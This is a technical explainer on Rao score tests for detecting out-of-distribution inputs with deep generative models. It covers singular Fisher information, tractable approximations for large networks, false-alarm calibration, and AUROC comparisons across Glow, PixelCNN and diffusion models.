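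The pseudo-inverse I⁺ still allows a test. It inverts the nonzero eigenvalues of I and leaves the zero ones at zero, which drops the directions that carry no information. The table shows S = Uᵀ(nI)⁺U at three of the equivalent parameter values.

| (a, b) | Score of one observation | Rank of I | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (y tanh x, 0) | 1 | (Σ y tanh x)²/(0.394n) |
| (1, 0) | (0, yx) | 1 | (Σ yx)²/n |
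| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 for every data set |

Each row tests the same null hypothesis with a different statistic. When y is pure noise, the first two statistics have a chi-squared limit with one degree of freedom. The third test never rejects the null hypothesis, even when it is false.

This works for any fixed null hypothesis with a correct model. If I has rank r, the score varies in only r directions. Standardising those r components and applying the central limit theorem gives a chi-squared limit with r degrees of freedom. If the user miscounts the degrees of freedom and uses the threshold for two, 5.99, the nominal 5% test in the first row would flag only 1.4% of normal batches.

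### Symmetries in network weights

Neural networks have many equivalent sets of weights, but only some of these equivalences make I singular. Swapping two hidden units along with all their connections leaves the network's output unchanged, as does reversing the signs of all the weights into and out of a tanh unit. A layer of ten tanh units therefore has 10! × 2¹⁰, or about 3.7 billion, equivalent settings. These settings are generally separate points that no small change of weights connects, so these symmetries don't by themselves make I singular.

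Continuous symmetries always lower the rank of I. For example, a ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so multiplying its incoming weights and bias by any positive number c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the network's output unchanged. Varying c therefore doesn't change the log-likelihood of any input, and the score has no component in the direction the parameters move. Each ReLU unit with nonzero weights thus gives I a zero eigenvalue, and in a network with 1,000 such units, the rank of I is at most P − 1,000.

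Other directions become unidentifiable only at particular parameter values. If a unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights have no effect on the output, as in the tanh example at a = 0. If two units have identical incoming weights, only the sum of their outgoing weights affects the output.

In principle, the pseudo-inverse handles all of these cases. If Iv = 0 for some direction v, the score has no component along v for almost every input with positive density under the model, so dropping v does not reduce what a score test can detect. The pseudo-inverse is less safe when I is estimated. An average of uuᵀ over m inputs has rank at most m, so with fewer inputs than parameters, its pseudo-inverse can also discard directions in which an unusual input would have stood out.

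### Why the other classical tests fail first

In the tanh example, the likelihood-ratio test fits both a and b to the new data instead of holding them at one value. In large samples, this amounts to maximizing the score statistic for a over b. For each fixed b, the statistic has a chi-squared limit with one degree of freedom, but its maximum over all b is larger. A rough calculation gives a false-alarm rate of about 9% at the threshold of 3.84. The Wald test requires the estimate of b to converge as n grows, which it can't do when the data contain no information about b.

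The likelihood ratio can fail much more badly. Brazzale and Mameli (2022), in *Likelihood Asymptotics in Nonregular Settings*, describe testing whether data come from one normal distribution or a mixture of two, with unknown means and variances. Without suitable constraints, the statistic tends to infinity even when there is only one distribution. They warn that simulating its limiting distribution would give totally misleading results.

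Even an identifiable model can have a singular I. Suppose the instrument's readings have variance 1 and mean θ³, and the true θ is 0. Different values of θ give different means, but at θ = 0 the score 3θ²(x − θ³) is zero for every reading, so I = 0. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the cube root of x̄, so its typical error shrinks like n^(−1/6) instead of n^(−1/2) and is still about 0.1 after a million readings. The estimate also isn't approximately normal, because after that many readings it is more likely to be near 0.09 or −0.09 than near the true value.

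*Likelihood-based inference with singular information matrix* (Rotnitzky, Cox and colleagues, 2000) gives a general theory for identifiable models in which the rank of I is one less than full. With a single parameter, let s be the order of the first derivative of the log-likelihood that isn't always zero at the true value. The error of the estimate shrinks like n^(−1/(2s)). If s is odd, the likelihood-ratio statistic keeps its chi-squared limit with one degree of freedom. If s is even, the statistic is zero half of the time in the limit and chi-squared with one degree of freedom the other half. The next table gives false-alarm rates for nominal 5% tests of θ = 0 with normal readings, including a case with mean θ², where s is even.

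| Mean of the readings | Score test with I⁺ | Likelihood-ratio test | Wald test |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| θ² | 0% | 2.5% | 16% |
| θ³ | 0% | 5% | 51% |

The score test avoids excess false alarms here only by having no power.

Rotnitzky and colleagues began with surveys in which a person's answer may influence whether they respond. When the answer has no influence, the scores of two parameters are proportional, so I is singular. When it has little influence, researchers may know fairly well how large a correction the average answer needs, but have almost no idea whether to add or subtract it.

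### Fitted values near a singular point

Trained parameters are estimates, so the guarantee for a fixed null hypothesis does not automatically apply to them. Suppose y is pure noise and a user fits the tanh model to m examples. The fitted b could be almost anything, and the fitted a will be close to zero but not exactly zero, so I has rank 2. One eigenvalue of I is tiny, but the corresponding squared score is equally small, so dividing it by the eigenvalue gives a term of ordinary size. If n is large and m is much larger than n, S for new data is approximately chi-squared with two degrees of freedom, rather than the one it has at a = 0.

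The cutoff below which the user treats an eigenvalue as zero therefore determines the distribution. Either choice works if the threshold matches the number of directions kept, but keeping both directions and using the threshold for one degree of freedom gives a false-alarm rate of 14.7%. In a trained network, the eigenvalues of I often range over many orders of magnitude with no clear gap, so there may be no natural cutoff. If m isn't much larger than n, dividing S by 1 + n/m no longer removes the effect of fitting, because that correction assumes approximately normal estimates.

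*Identification and Estimation of Nonsymmetric Determinantal Point Processes* (2026), which studies models of random subsets, uses a pseudo-inverse and r degrees of freedom where the rank of I is constant around θ₀. Where one part of the model vanishes and the rank drops, the score contains no information about that part, so inference about it requires a separate analysis.

The jump in degrees of freedom has a remedy in some models. Ekvall and Bottai, in *Confidence Regions Near Singular Information and Boundary Points With Applications to Mixed Models* (2021), define S at a singular point as its limit from nearby regular points. For readings with mean θ³ and θ ≠ 0,

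S = [3θ² n(x̄ − θ³)]² / (9θ⁴ n) = n(x̄ − θ³)².

The factors of θ cancel, so S approaches n x̄² as θ approaches 0. Using this limit as the statistic at θ = 0 gives a test with an exact chi-squared distribution and ordinary power against a change in the mean. In effect, this replaces the score, which is zero at θ = 0, with a higher derivative of the log-likelihood. If S used the observed information instead of the expected information, the limit would be zero.

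They prove that, under certain conditions, such a limit exists and has a chi-squared distribution in large samples, with as many degrees of freedom as tested parameters. The result is uniform, meaning that the largest error in coverage over any closed and bounded set of parameter values shrinks to zero as the sample grows, so a user does not need to know how close the true value is to a singular point. They mainly apply the result to models with random differences between groups, where the size of those differences may be zero. When that size is zero, its maximum-likelihood estimate is exactly zero about half the time.

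The theorem doesn't cover most networks. It requires regular points arbitrarily close to every singular one, but a ReLU network has a singular I everywhere because of its rescaling symmetry. A user could remove that symmetry by fixing the scale of each unit, but would still have to check the remaining conditions. The theorem also assumes a correct model, a fixed P and a growing n, and it applies to hypothesised parameter values, not fitted ones.

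Lee (2024), in *Locally Regular and Efficient Tests in Non-Regular Semiparametric Models*, shows more generally that a parameter can be tested reliably even when it can't be estimated reliably. One example is the model y = f(x₁ + θx₂) + noise, where the function f is unknown. If f is flat, the data contain no information about θ, and if f is nearly flat, the usual estimates of θ are unreliable. Lee proves that tests built on Neyman's corrected score still do not reject a true value of θ too often in large samples. But in these tests f is a nuisance and the null hypothesis specifies a value for θ, whereas a flagging test on every weight can only use the fitted values as its null hypothesis.

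In a regular model, Bayesian predictions from m examples have an average divergence from the truth of about P/(2m). Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory shows that in a singular model that contains the truth, P/2 is replaced by a number called the learning coefficient, which is never larger than P/2 and can be much smaller. For the tanh model with pure noise, it is 1/2, while P/2 is 1. Counting weights can therefore overstate how far a fitted network's predictions are from the truth. But this result applies to predictions averaged over many plausible parameter values, and it does not give the distribution of S at the single set of weights that training produces.

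## How is the statistic computed for networks with millions of weights?

The exact statistic requires the inverse of the Fisher information matrix I, which has P rows and P columns. Dauncey and colleagues used a Glow model with about 44 million parameters, so its matrix has about 1.9 × 10¹⁵ entries. Storing them at four bytes each would take some 7,700 terabytes, and inverting the matrix by standard methods would take on the order of 10²³ operations.

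For networks of this size, researchers therefore replace I with a simpler matrix. This makes S feasible to compute, but it also changes the null distribution, even in large batches from a correct model.

### One variance for each weight

Bergamin and colleagues keep only the diagonal of the matrix, which amounts to treating the gradients of different weights as uncorrelated. They go through the training images one at a time, compute the gradient of each image's log-likelihood, and square every entry. The average of these squares for weight j, written dⱼ, estimates how much that weight's gradient usually varies. For a new image with score u, the statistic is

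S_diag = Σ uⱼ² / (dⱼ + ε),

where the sum runs over all P weights and the damping constant ε = 10⁻⁸ prevents division by zero. (Their published algorithm takes the square root, which doesn't affect the ranking.) For the 44-million-parameter Glow, the diagonal would take up only 176 megabytes.

The dⱼ are computed from training images, so they are the diagonal of an empirical Fisher. The definition of I uses images generated by the model, but a PixelCNN generates an image one pixel at a time, so large samples are slow to produce.

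Replacing I with the identity matrix takes even less computation and reduces S to the squared length of the gradient, but the result depends on the scale of each weight. If one weight is stored at a tenth of its size and multiplied by ten when used, the model stays the same, but that weight's squared gradient becomes 100 times larger. In S_diag, dⱼ grows by the same factor, so the change cancels as long as ε is negligible.

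Whether ε is negligible depends on the units of the log-likelihood. Many programs report bits per dimension. For a 32 × 32 colour image, differentiating that figure instead of the natural log-likelihood divides every gradient by about 2,130 and every dⱼ by about 4.5 million. A previously harmless ε could then exceed most of the dⱼ and make S_diag behave much like the squared gradient length. Dauncey and colleagues also point out that some layers have gradients so small that this ε would erase their contribution.

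### One scale for each layer

Dauncey and colleagues found that a given layer's gradients were similar in size across batches, but that sizes differed by orders of magnitude between layers. The length of the whole gradient therefore reflects only a few layers. To address this, they treat each layer's block of I as a constant times the identity matrix. The score statistic for layer j is then proportional to fⱼ, the squared length of that layer's gradient.

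They compute log fⱼ for normal images kept out of training, and fit a normal distribution with mean μⱼ and standard deviation σⱼ. The value for a new image is the sum of the negative log-densities over all layers, which is

Σ (zⱼ²/2 + log σⱼ) + constant, where zⱼ = (log fⱼ − μⱼ)/σⱼ.

The method does not need to estimate the constant that multiplies the identity matrix, because the constant would shift log fⱼ and μⱼ equally. For a batch, the method uses the gradient of the summed log-likelihood and fits the normal distributions to batches of the same size.

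Unlike Rao's test, this method flags unusually small gradients as well as large ones, because it squares zⱼ. It would therefore flag the jammed instrument that always returns θ₀. That instrument's score is zero, so S is zero too, but the logarithm of a squared score falls without limit as the score approaches zero.

If the log fⱼ were independent and normal, the sum of the zⱼ² would follow a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per layer, or 1,353 for this Glow model. This would hold even for single images, but it would come from the curves fitted to held-out data, not from Rao's theorem. Dauncey and colleagues report a strong correlation between adjacent layers that fades quickly with distance. If neighbouring layers had a correlation of 0.5 and all other pairs were independent, a nominal 5% test would flag about 9% of ordinary images.

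### Correlations within a layer

Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021) derive the score statistic in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* by asking how much the parameters would need to change if the new image were added to the m training images. To second order, the best change is I⁻¹u/m, and it improves the fit to the enlarged data set by uᵀI⁻¹u/(2m). This improvement is S for a single image, multiplied by the constant 1/(2m).

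They compute it separately for each layer, with a method that takes account of correlations between weights. In a fully connected layer, the gradient for one image is a table of products hₐδ_b, where hₐ is the signal entering through input a and δ_b is the derivative of the loss with respect to the signal at output b. The method has four steps:

1. Over the training images, average the products of pairs of inputs to get a matrix A, and the products of pairs of output derivatives to get a matrix B.
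2. Find the eigenvectors of A and B, and use them to rotate the gradient table of each image.
3. Average the square of each rotated entry over the training images. For a new image, divide each squared entry by its average and add up the results to get the layer's statistic.
4. Subtract the layer's mean on the training data, divide by its standard deviation there, and take the largest result over all layers. If every result is negative, the final value is zero.

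For a layer with 400 inputs and 400 outputs, the full matrix would have 25.6 billion entries, while A and B have 160,000 each. The saving relies on assuming that products of inputs are uncorrelated with products of output derivatives. Step 3 corrects the variances that follow from this assumption, but not the eigenvectors.

The method processed about 110 images per second on one graphics card. Likelihood regret, an earlier method that refits part of a variational autoencoder to every new image, processed about 2.5 per second.

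Taking the maximum across layers gives the final value a null distribution very different from chi-squared. If a network had 20 layers whose standardised statistics were independent and normally distributed, at least one would exceed the usual 5% threshold of 1.64 for 64% of ordinary images. Keeping the false-alarm rate at 5% would require a threshold of 2.80. In real networks, the layer statistics are neither independent nor normally distributed, so the threshold has to be estimated from data.

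### A few dominant directions

Kim, Shin and Kim (2021), in *Locally Most Powerful Bayesian Test for Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Deep Generative Models*, also imagine adding the new image to the training set. Let H be minus the average second derivative of the log-likelihood over the training data. They compare the fitted parameters θ₀ with

θ₁ = θ₀ + H⁻¹u/m,

which approximates the result of retraining with the extra image. Their statistic is log p(x; θ₁) − log p(x; θ₀), or approximately uᵀH⁻¹u/m. It is twice the gain in the derivation by Choi and colleagues because it leaves out the cost to the fit of the training images.

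The paper claims that this test is locally most powerful, meaning that no other alternative near θ₀ gives a higher chance that the likelihood ratio exceeds a given threshold. But the best alternative depends on how distance from θ₀ is measured, which the paper's definition doesn't specify. For a small step Δ, the gain in log-likelihood is approximately uᵀΔ. Among steps of equal ordinary length, the one along u gains most, which gives the squared gradient length as the statistic. The step along H⁻¹u is best only if length is measured with H, as √(ΔᵀHΔ).

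In trained networks, H usually has some negative eigenvalues, because training does not end exactly at a maximum, and most of its eigenvalues are close to zero. Kim and colleagues therefore keep only the r largest eigenvalues γᵢ and their eigenvectors vᵢ, which gives

uᵀH⁻¹u ≈ Σ (vᵢᵀu)²/γᵢ.

They use r = 20 for Glow and r = 30 for a variational autoencoder. They find the eigenvectors by repeatedly multiplying H by a vector. Each multiplication takes about as much computation as a gradient and doesn't require the whole matrix. Finding the eigenvectors took 2,543 seconds for an autoencoder with 1.07 million parameters, compared with 13,448 seconds for training. Testing an image took about 0.11 seconds with a slightly larger autoencoder.

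The test would miss an unusual image whose gradient lies almost entirely outside these 20 or 30 directions. But using 30 eigenvalues gave the best detection in an experiment on a network with over a million parameters. Kim and colleagues suggest that the remaining directions contribute mostly noise, because moving the weights along them hardly changes the output.

For the autoencoder, they differentiate only with respect to the encoder's weights. The density of a variational autoencoder does not depend on its encoder, so the true score for these weights is zero for every image. The gradient they use comes entirely from the gap between the log-likelihood and its lower bound. This gradient may well be useful for detection, but Rao's theorem does not apply to it.

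### The Fisher kernel and the Mahalanobis distance

Two older methods for comparing inputs are closely related to S. In the late 1990s, Tommi Jaakkola and David Haussler introduced the Fisher kernel, which measures the similarity of two inputs x and x′ as

k(x, x′) = u(x)ᵀ I⁻¹ u(x′).

It is large when both inputs pull the parameters in the same direction. For a single input, S is simply k(x, x).

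The kernel also gives a test of whether two samples come from the same distribution. The test uses the maximum mean discrepancy, which is the distance between the two samples' average values of I^(−1/2)u. After an exact fit, the training average is zero, so the squared discrepancy between the training data and a batch of n new inputs is S/n. After a rough fit, the training average is not zero, and the discrepancy subtracts it, as Neyman's correction does.

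Bergamin and colleagues tried the statistic with and without subtracting the average training gradient. With the diagonal matrix, both versions detected unusual images about equally well, so they chose the simpler statistic S. With the identity matrix, subtracting the average sometimes made a large difference. For a hierarchical variational autoencoder trained on SVHN, it raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 images from 0.10 to 0.45. The average training gradient should be close to zero after a good fit, so this increase suggests that it was not.

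The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point lies from the centre of a distribution, relative to the spread in that direction. For a normal distribution with unknown mean μ and known covariance matrix Σ, the score is Σ⁻¹(x − μ) and the Fisher information is Σ⁻¹. Therefore

S = (x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ),

which is exactly the squared Mahalanobis distance.

In 2018, Kimin Lee and colleagues used this distance to flag unusual inputs to a classifier. They fitted a normal distribution to the network's internal features for each class, with one covariance matrix for all classes, and measured the distance from a new input to the nearest class mean. Bergamin and colleagues show that this method is approximately a test based on the Fisher kernel of a mixture of normal distributions, where only the class means count as parameters. The result requires K equally common, well-separated classes, and S is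 then approximately K times the squared distance to the nearest mean.

The factor K affects the null distribution. With 10 classes and 100 features, the model has 1,000 parameters. If the mixture is correct, S for a single input is approximately 10 times a chi-squared variable with 100 degrees of freedom. Its mean is 1,000, the same as for a chi-squared variable with 1,000 degrees of freedom, but its standard deviation is 141 instead of 45. A nominal 5% test with 1,000 degrees of freedom would therefore flag about 29% of normal inputs. Dividing S by 10 and using 100 degrees of freedom would correct this.

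### Effective degrees of freedom

If a user replaces I with another invertible matrix M and the mean score of normal inputs is zero, the large-batch limit of the statistic is a weighted sum of squared standard normal variables, as it is for a wrong model. The weights w are now the eigenvalues of M⁻¹J, where J is the covariance of the scores of normal inputs. They can be unequal even if the model is correct.

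A common approximation replaces the weighted sum with a chi-squared variable multiplied by a constant. The constant and the degrees of freedom ν follow from matching the mean and variance:

constant = Σw² / Σw, and ν = (Σw)² / Σw².

If all the weights are equal, ν is P. If a few are much larger than the rest, ν is close to the number of large ones. Suppose a million network weights have uncorrelated gradients, with variance 1 for 1,000 of them and 0.0001 for the others. The squared gradient length has about 1,210 effective degrees of freedom.

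Rescaling each weight's gradient removes differences in variance but not correlations. If the dⱼ are accurate and ε is negligible, the weights of S_diag are the eigenvalues of the gradients' correlation matrix. They add up to P, and

ν = P / [1 + (P − 1)r²],

where r² is the mean squared correlation between the gradients of two different weights. When P is large, even tiny correlations have a big effect. The table gives the results for a million parameters. Its last column assumes that the weighted sum has the shape of a scaled chi-squared distribution.

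| Typical correlation r | Effective degrees of freedom | Standard deviation of S_diag | Normal batches flagged by the nominal 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,414 | 5% |
| 0.001 | 500,000 | 2,000 | 12% |
| 0.01 | 9,900 | 14,200 | 43% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 141,000 | 47% |

Measurements by Dauncey and colleagues suggest that correlations are far from negligible. They estimated parts of I for a Glow model from 1,024 generated images, looking at about 50 weights at a time. The diagonal entries were on average about five times as large as the others, and the authors cite this as support for ignoring the others. But a layer has far more entries off the diagonal than on it. If the same ratio held throughout a layer with k weights, its squared gradient length would have at most

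k / [1 + 0.04(k − 1)]

effective degrees of freedom. This is 17 for 50 weights and never exceeds 25, however large the layer. The ratio may be smaller for weights that are far apart in a layer, but sampling error is unlikely to explain it. With 1,024 images, uncorrelated gradients would give a ratio of about 0.025 instead of 0.2, unless they had very heavy tails.

The four methods therefore have different null distributions in large batches:

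| Method | Replacement for I | Null distribution in large batches |
|---|---|---|
| Bergamin and colleagues | Diagonal of the empirical Fisher | Weighted sum of P terms with mean P |
| Dauncey and colleagues | One constant per layer | Weighted sum within each layer, then a sum of squared z-scores |
| Choi and colleagues | Rotated diagonal for each layer | Maximum of standardised weighted sums |
| Kim and colleagues | The r largest eigenvalues of H | Weighted sum of r terms |

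With a correct model and an accurate H, the weights in the last row are all 1, so the statistic multiplied by m has an ordinary chi-squared limit with r degrees of freedom. With r = 20, the batch can also be much smaller than a test on millions of directions would need. But this limit doesn't apply to the autoencoder's encoder gradients, and it doesn't make chi-squared p-values valid for single images.

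### Using training gradients in place of I

If ε is negligible, the average of S_diag over the training images is P by construction, because uⱼ²/dⱼ averages exactly 1 for each of the P weights over the images used to compute dⱼ. This would be true even of an untrained network or a model of random noise, so a match between the average and the chi-squared mean provides no evidence about the null distribution. The same applies to the layer statistics of Choi and colleagues before they are standardised, because step 3 also divides by training averages.

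The average over held-out normal images is more informative. Suppose a network has partly memorised its training images, so that their gradients are half as large as those of new images. The dⱼ are then four times too small, and S_diag averages 4P for new normal images. With a million parameters, a chi-squared test would flag nearly all of them.

Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019) warn against treating the empirical Fisher as an estimate of the Fisher information in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*. For a model that predicts an output y from an input x, the Fisher information averages over outputs drawn from the model's predictions, while the empirical Fisher uses the observed training outputs. The two matrices agree only if the predictions are close to the true distribution of y.

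The empirical Fisher can differ from the Fisher information even in linear regression with a known noise variance of 1. For an input x with residual e, the squared score is e²x², and its average under the model is x². If the training residuals have an average square of 0.25 at every x, the empirical Fisher is a quarter of the Fisher information, and using it in the test makes S four times as large.

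Kunstner and colleagues' warning concerns training algorithms, which use the matrix to choose the direction of each step. For controlling false alarms, held-out real data are the better source for the matrix, since they estimate J. The warning still matters when comparing papers or software, because some programmers have used the empirical Fisher in methods designed for the Fisher information, and some papers call the empirical Fisher simply "the Fisher". Statisticians also use "empirical Fisher" for a third matrix, which combines observed inputs with outputs drawn from the model.

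### What the spread of the statistic reveals

Dauncey and colleagues give a theoretical reason for fitting normal distributions to log fⱼ. They expect fⱼ to be proportional to a chi-squared variable with as many degrees of freedom as the layer has weights, and the logarithm of such a variable is close to normal. They report that the normal distributions fit well.

A good fit does not confirm the chi-squared distribution, because many other positive quantities also have roughly normal logarithms. The chi-squared distribution also implies a specific spread. With k degrees of freedom, it has mean k and standard deviation √(2k), so for large k the logarithm has a standard deviation of about √(2/k). For a layer with 10,000 weights this is 0.014, so 95% of normal images would have values of fⱼ within about 3% of the typical value. The fitting procedure doesn't test this prediction, because it estimates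 σⱼ from the data.

A user can check it by computing 2/σⱼ², which is roughly the layer's effective degrees of freedom. If σⱼ is 0.2, this gives 50, even if the layer has 10,000 weights. Dauncey and colleagues have published their gradient norms, so anyone can make this comparison for their models.

Their detection results suggest that the real spreads are much wider than predicted. If all 1,353 layers had a standard deviation of 0.014, an unusual image that changed each fⱼ by only 1% would raise the sum of squared z-scores by about 680, or 13 standard deviations if the layers were independent. Almost any unusual image would then be easy to detect. But the Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of only 0.52 for single photographs of faces from CelebA. The faces are very unlikely to have matched the usual CIFAR-10 gradients to within a fraction of 1% in nearly every layer.

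A plot by Bergamin and colleagues also suggests that the score statistic S varies more than the chi-squared distribution predicts. It shows the statistic for validation images under a PixelCNN++ trained on FashionMNIST, on an axis marked from 0 to 5 million. The paper does not give the number of parameters, but for any network with up to 5 million, the chi-squared standard deviation would be below 3,200. The images would then form an almost flat line, and there would be little reason to choose an axis with that range. Even a standard deviation of 100,000 would require 5 billion parameters. If the plotted values are square roots, as in the published algorithm, the spread of S is larger still.

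Correlations between weights explain only part of this spread. The size of the gradient also varies between images, and an image whose gradient is 10% larger than usual in every weight has a value of S that is 21% higher. These differences don't average out when n = 1, because the central limit theorem applies only when n is large. Effective degrees of freedom computed from single images therefore reflect both the correlations and the differences in gradient size, and may be different for batches.

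### More weights than training images

The statistic can be computed without storing the whole empirical Fisher. Let F be the average of uuᵀ over m training images. The Woodbury matrix identity expresses uᵀ(F + εI_P)⁻¹u, where I_P is the identity matrix, in terms of dot products between gradients, so the only matrix to invert is m × m. For 50,000 images, that matrix takes up 10 gigabytes. Storing the gradients of the 44-million-parameter Glow would take another 8.8 terabytes, which is still far less than the 7,700 terabytes needed for the full Fisher.

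The result would still be a poor test, because 50,000 gradients contain no information about most of the 44 million directions. Let G be the matrix whose m rows are the training gradients, so that F = GᵀG/m. If the rows are linearly independent, then

G F⁺ Gᵀ = m × (the m × m identity matrix),

where F⁺ is the pseudo-inverse. The diagonal entries are the statistics of the training images, so every training image has exactly the same value, m. For 50,000 images that value is 50,000, whether the image is a typical photograph or a mislabelled blank square. A threshold based on the training images would be meaningless.

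The gradient of a new image generally has a part that no combination of training gradients can reproduce. The pseudo-inverse drops this part, but with damping, the part adds its squared length divided by ε to the statistic. If the squared length is 1, this adds 100 for ε = 0.01 and 100 million for ε = 10⁻⁸, while the statistic of a training image can't exceed 50,000. With a small ε, even ordinary new images would therefore all look extremely unusual next to the training data, and their ranking would depend almost entirely on the length of this part.

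Avoiding the problem by generating images from the model would take a lot of computation, because the user would need at least 44 million images for the estimated matrix to have full rank and many more for an accurate inverse.

The four practical methods avoid the problem by estimating fewer quantities. Each dⱼ in the diagonal version is a separate average over all the training images, so its accuracy doesn't depend on P. For the layer with 400 inputs and 400 outputs, A and B each describe only 400 directions, and a few thousand images are enough to estimate them reasonably well. Choi and colleagues varied the number of images used to estimate their matrix from 10 to 10,000. Detection was already good with 10 and improved gradually with more. A rough estimate of scale can therefore be enough to rank images, but a chi-squared p-value also requires the right correlations, which these methods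 ignore or only approximate.

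## How well do these tests detect unusual data?

Most experiments on these statistics report the AUROC, which depends only on how a statistic ranks the inputs. It therefore can't show whether a test is calibrated, meaning that a nominal 5% test flags 5% of ordinary inputs. For example, with single readings from the laboratory instrument, fitting σ as well as the mean leaves the ranking unchanged, but the nominal 0.1% test then flags 2.3% of normal readings.

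A test with a good AUROC can have low power even when its threshold is correct. The next table assumes that the statistic has a bell-shaped distribution with the same standard deviation for ordinary and unusual inputs.

| AUROC | Unusual inputs caught at a 5% false-alarm rate | Caught at a 1% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 75% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 24% | 9% |
| 0.55 | 7% | 2% |

### The score statistic in three kinds of image model

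On each of their main training sets, Bergamin and colleagues trained five generative models: two versions of PixelCNN++, two of Glow, and one hierarchical variational autoencoder, which has several layers of hidden variables. They tested single images with the score statistic S (using one variance per weight), the typicality test and the plain length of the gradient. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC among the five models.

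| Normal data / OOD data | Score statistic | Typicality | Gradient length |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST / MNIST | 0.87–0.96 | 0.48–0.83 | 0.77–0.95 |
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.64–0.79 | 0.65–0.87 | 0.78–0.86 |
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | 0.53–0.58 | 0.55 | 0.52–0.56 |

The score statistic outperformed the typicality test in all five models trained on clothing, but in only one of the five tested on house numbers. None of the methods could separate CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10. Under the assumptions of the first table, an AUROC of 0.58 means a test at the 5% level detects only about 9% of the unusual images.

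The typicality figure for the autoencoder trained on FashionMNIST is uncertain, because the main results give 0.49 and an appendix gives 0.83. Five retrained autoencoders averaged 0.51, so 0.49 is more plausible.

The plain gradient length beat the score statistic in all five models tested on SVHN, but it was less reliable in the reverse experiment. With SVHN as the normal data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, the gradient length had an AUROC of 0.92 in one Glow model, 0.57 in the other, 0.27 in PixelCNN++ and 0.10 in the autoencoder, while the score statistic stayed between 0.95 and 0.99. Dividing by each weight's usual variance, as the score statistic does, is therefore much safer when the user doesn't know what the unusual data will look like.

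Testing two images at a time improved the score statistic in every model. Its AUROC rose to 0.96–0.99 for MNIST, 0.66–0.86 for SVHN and 0.54–0.62 for CIFAR-100. Typicality's AUROC rose more on SVHN, to 0.77–0.96, but barely rose on CIFAR-100.

### Sensitivity to training and image preparation

Two models with the same likelihood can differ considerably as detectors. Bergamin and colleagues saved one Glow model at two points in its training on CIFAR-10, both with 3.62 bits per dimension on test images. On SVHN, the score statistic's AUROC was 0.79 at one point and 0.69 at the other, while typicality's changed only from 0.87 to 0.85. They also trained five autoencoders with the same architecture and procedure. Across the five, the score statistic's AUROC on SVHN had a standard deviation of 0.026, about nine times that of typicality. For models trained on FashionMNIST, typicality varied more.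 Nalisnick and colleagues had already found that how well the typicality test worked on a given pair of datasets varied drastically between generative models.

This sensitivity is a practical problem because users can't tell which checkpoint is best. The checkpoints have equal likelihoods, and measuring their AUROC requires examples of the unusual data.

How researchers resize the OOD images can matter even more. To test CelebA photographs on a model trained on CIFAR-10, they must shrink each face from 218 × 178 pixels to 32 × 32. Bilinear interpolation blends neighbouring pixels, while nearest-neighbour interpolation copies single pixels and leaves sharper edges. Across the five models, the score statistic had an AUROC of 0.59–0.75 with bilinear interpolation and 0.80–0.93 with nearest-neighbour interpolation. The AUROC for flagging low likelihood rose more, from 0.53–0.70 to 0.90–0.94.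 A high AUROC for CelebA may therefore reflect the resizing method more than the faces, and results from papers that resized differently aren't comparable.

### Layer-wise gradients across twenty pairings

Dauncey and colleagues ran a broader comparison with five sets of colour images: SVHN, CelebA, CIFAR-10, GTSRB (German traffic signs) and ImageNet32 (ImageNet photographs reduced to 32 × 32 pixels). They trained a Glow model and a diffusion model on each set, then tested each model on the other four. Their detector compares the gradient length in each layer with its usual value. They compared this detector with typicality, both on single images and on batches of five. The results below are averages of their published figures over the 20 pairings.

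| Model | Batch size | Mean AUROC, layer-wise gradients | Mean AUROC, typicality | Pairings where gradients did better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | 1 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 17 |
| Glow | 5 | 0.97 | 0.85 | 15, with one tie |
| Diffusion | 1 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 10 |
| Diffusion | 5 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 11 |

The gradient method did much better than typicality in some of the Glow results. For a model trained on traffic signs and tested on single house numbers, it scored 0.99, compared with 0.35 for typicality. For a model trained on ImageNet32 and tested on traffic signs, it scored 0.997, compared with 0.55.

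Both methods failed to detect single faces with the same ImageNet32 model. The AUROC was 0.30 for gradients and 0.29 for typicality, so both usually rated a face as more ordinary than an ImageNet32 test image. With batches of five, the gradient method rose to 0.85, while typicality reached only 0.43. Larger batches don't always solve the problem, though, since the gradient method reached only 0.42 on batches of five faces with the diffusion model trained on ImageNet32.

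The result also reversed with diffusion models on one of the field's standard dataset pairs. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, the gradient method detected single SVHN images with an AUROC of 0.56, compared with 0.90 for typicality. Dauncey and colleagues suggest that Glow benefits from having 1,353 layers to compare, whereas their diffusion model has only 276. The diffusion gradients also come from only one term of the likelihood bound, which may contribute to the difference.

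The researchers tested only images and say that large language models still need testing. Their main experiments compared their method only with typicality, and they do not claim to outperform the related methods of Bergamin and colleagues or Choi and colleagues. With a variational autoencoder that generated poor images, their single-image AUROC ranged from 0.43 to 0.67, and they conclude that detection depends mainly on how well the model has captured its training data.

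They also question whether a model trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet32 should reject other photographs, since no meaningful boundary separates the images in one set from those in the other. That is a fair defence for this pair, where the Glow model trained on ImageNet32 had an AUROC of 0.44, but it is less convincing for faces. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of animals and vehicles, so a user who trained on it could reasonably expect an alarm when every new image is a portrait.

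### Results from the other two methods

Kim and colleagues keep only the 20 or 30 dominant directions and report higher figures for variational autoencoders. They ran each experiment with five random seeds and compared their test with two other methods, likelihood regret and input complexity. Likelihood regret refits part of the model to each image, and input complexity adjusts the likelihood for how well an ordinary image compressor shrinks the image.

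| Normal data / OOD data | Dominant directions | Input complexity | Likelihood regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / SVHN | 0.931 | 0.912 | 0.875 |
| CIFAR-10 / CelebA | 0.783 | 0.641 | 0.714 |
| CIFAR-100 / SVHN | 0.956 | 0.912 | 0.820 |
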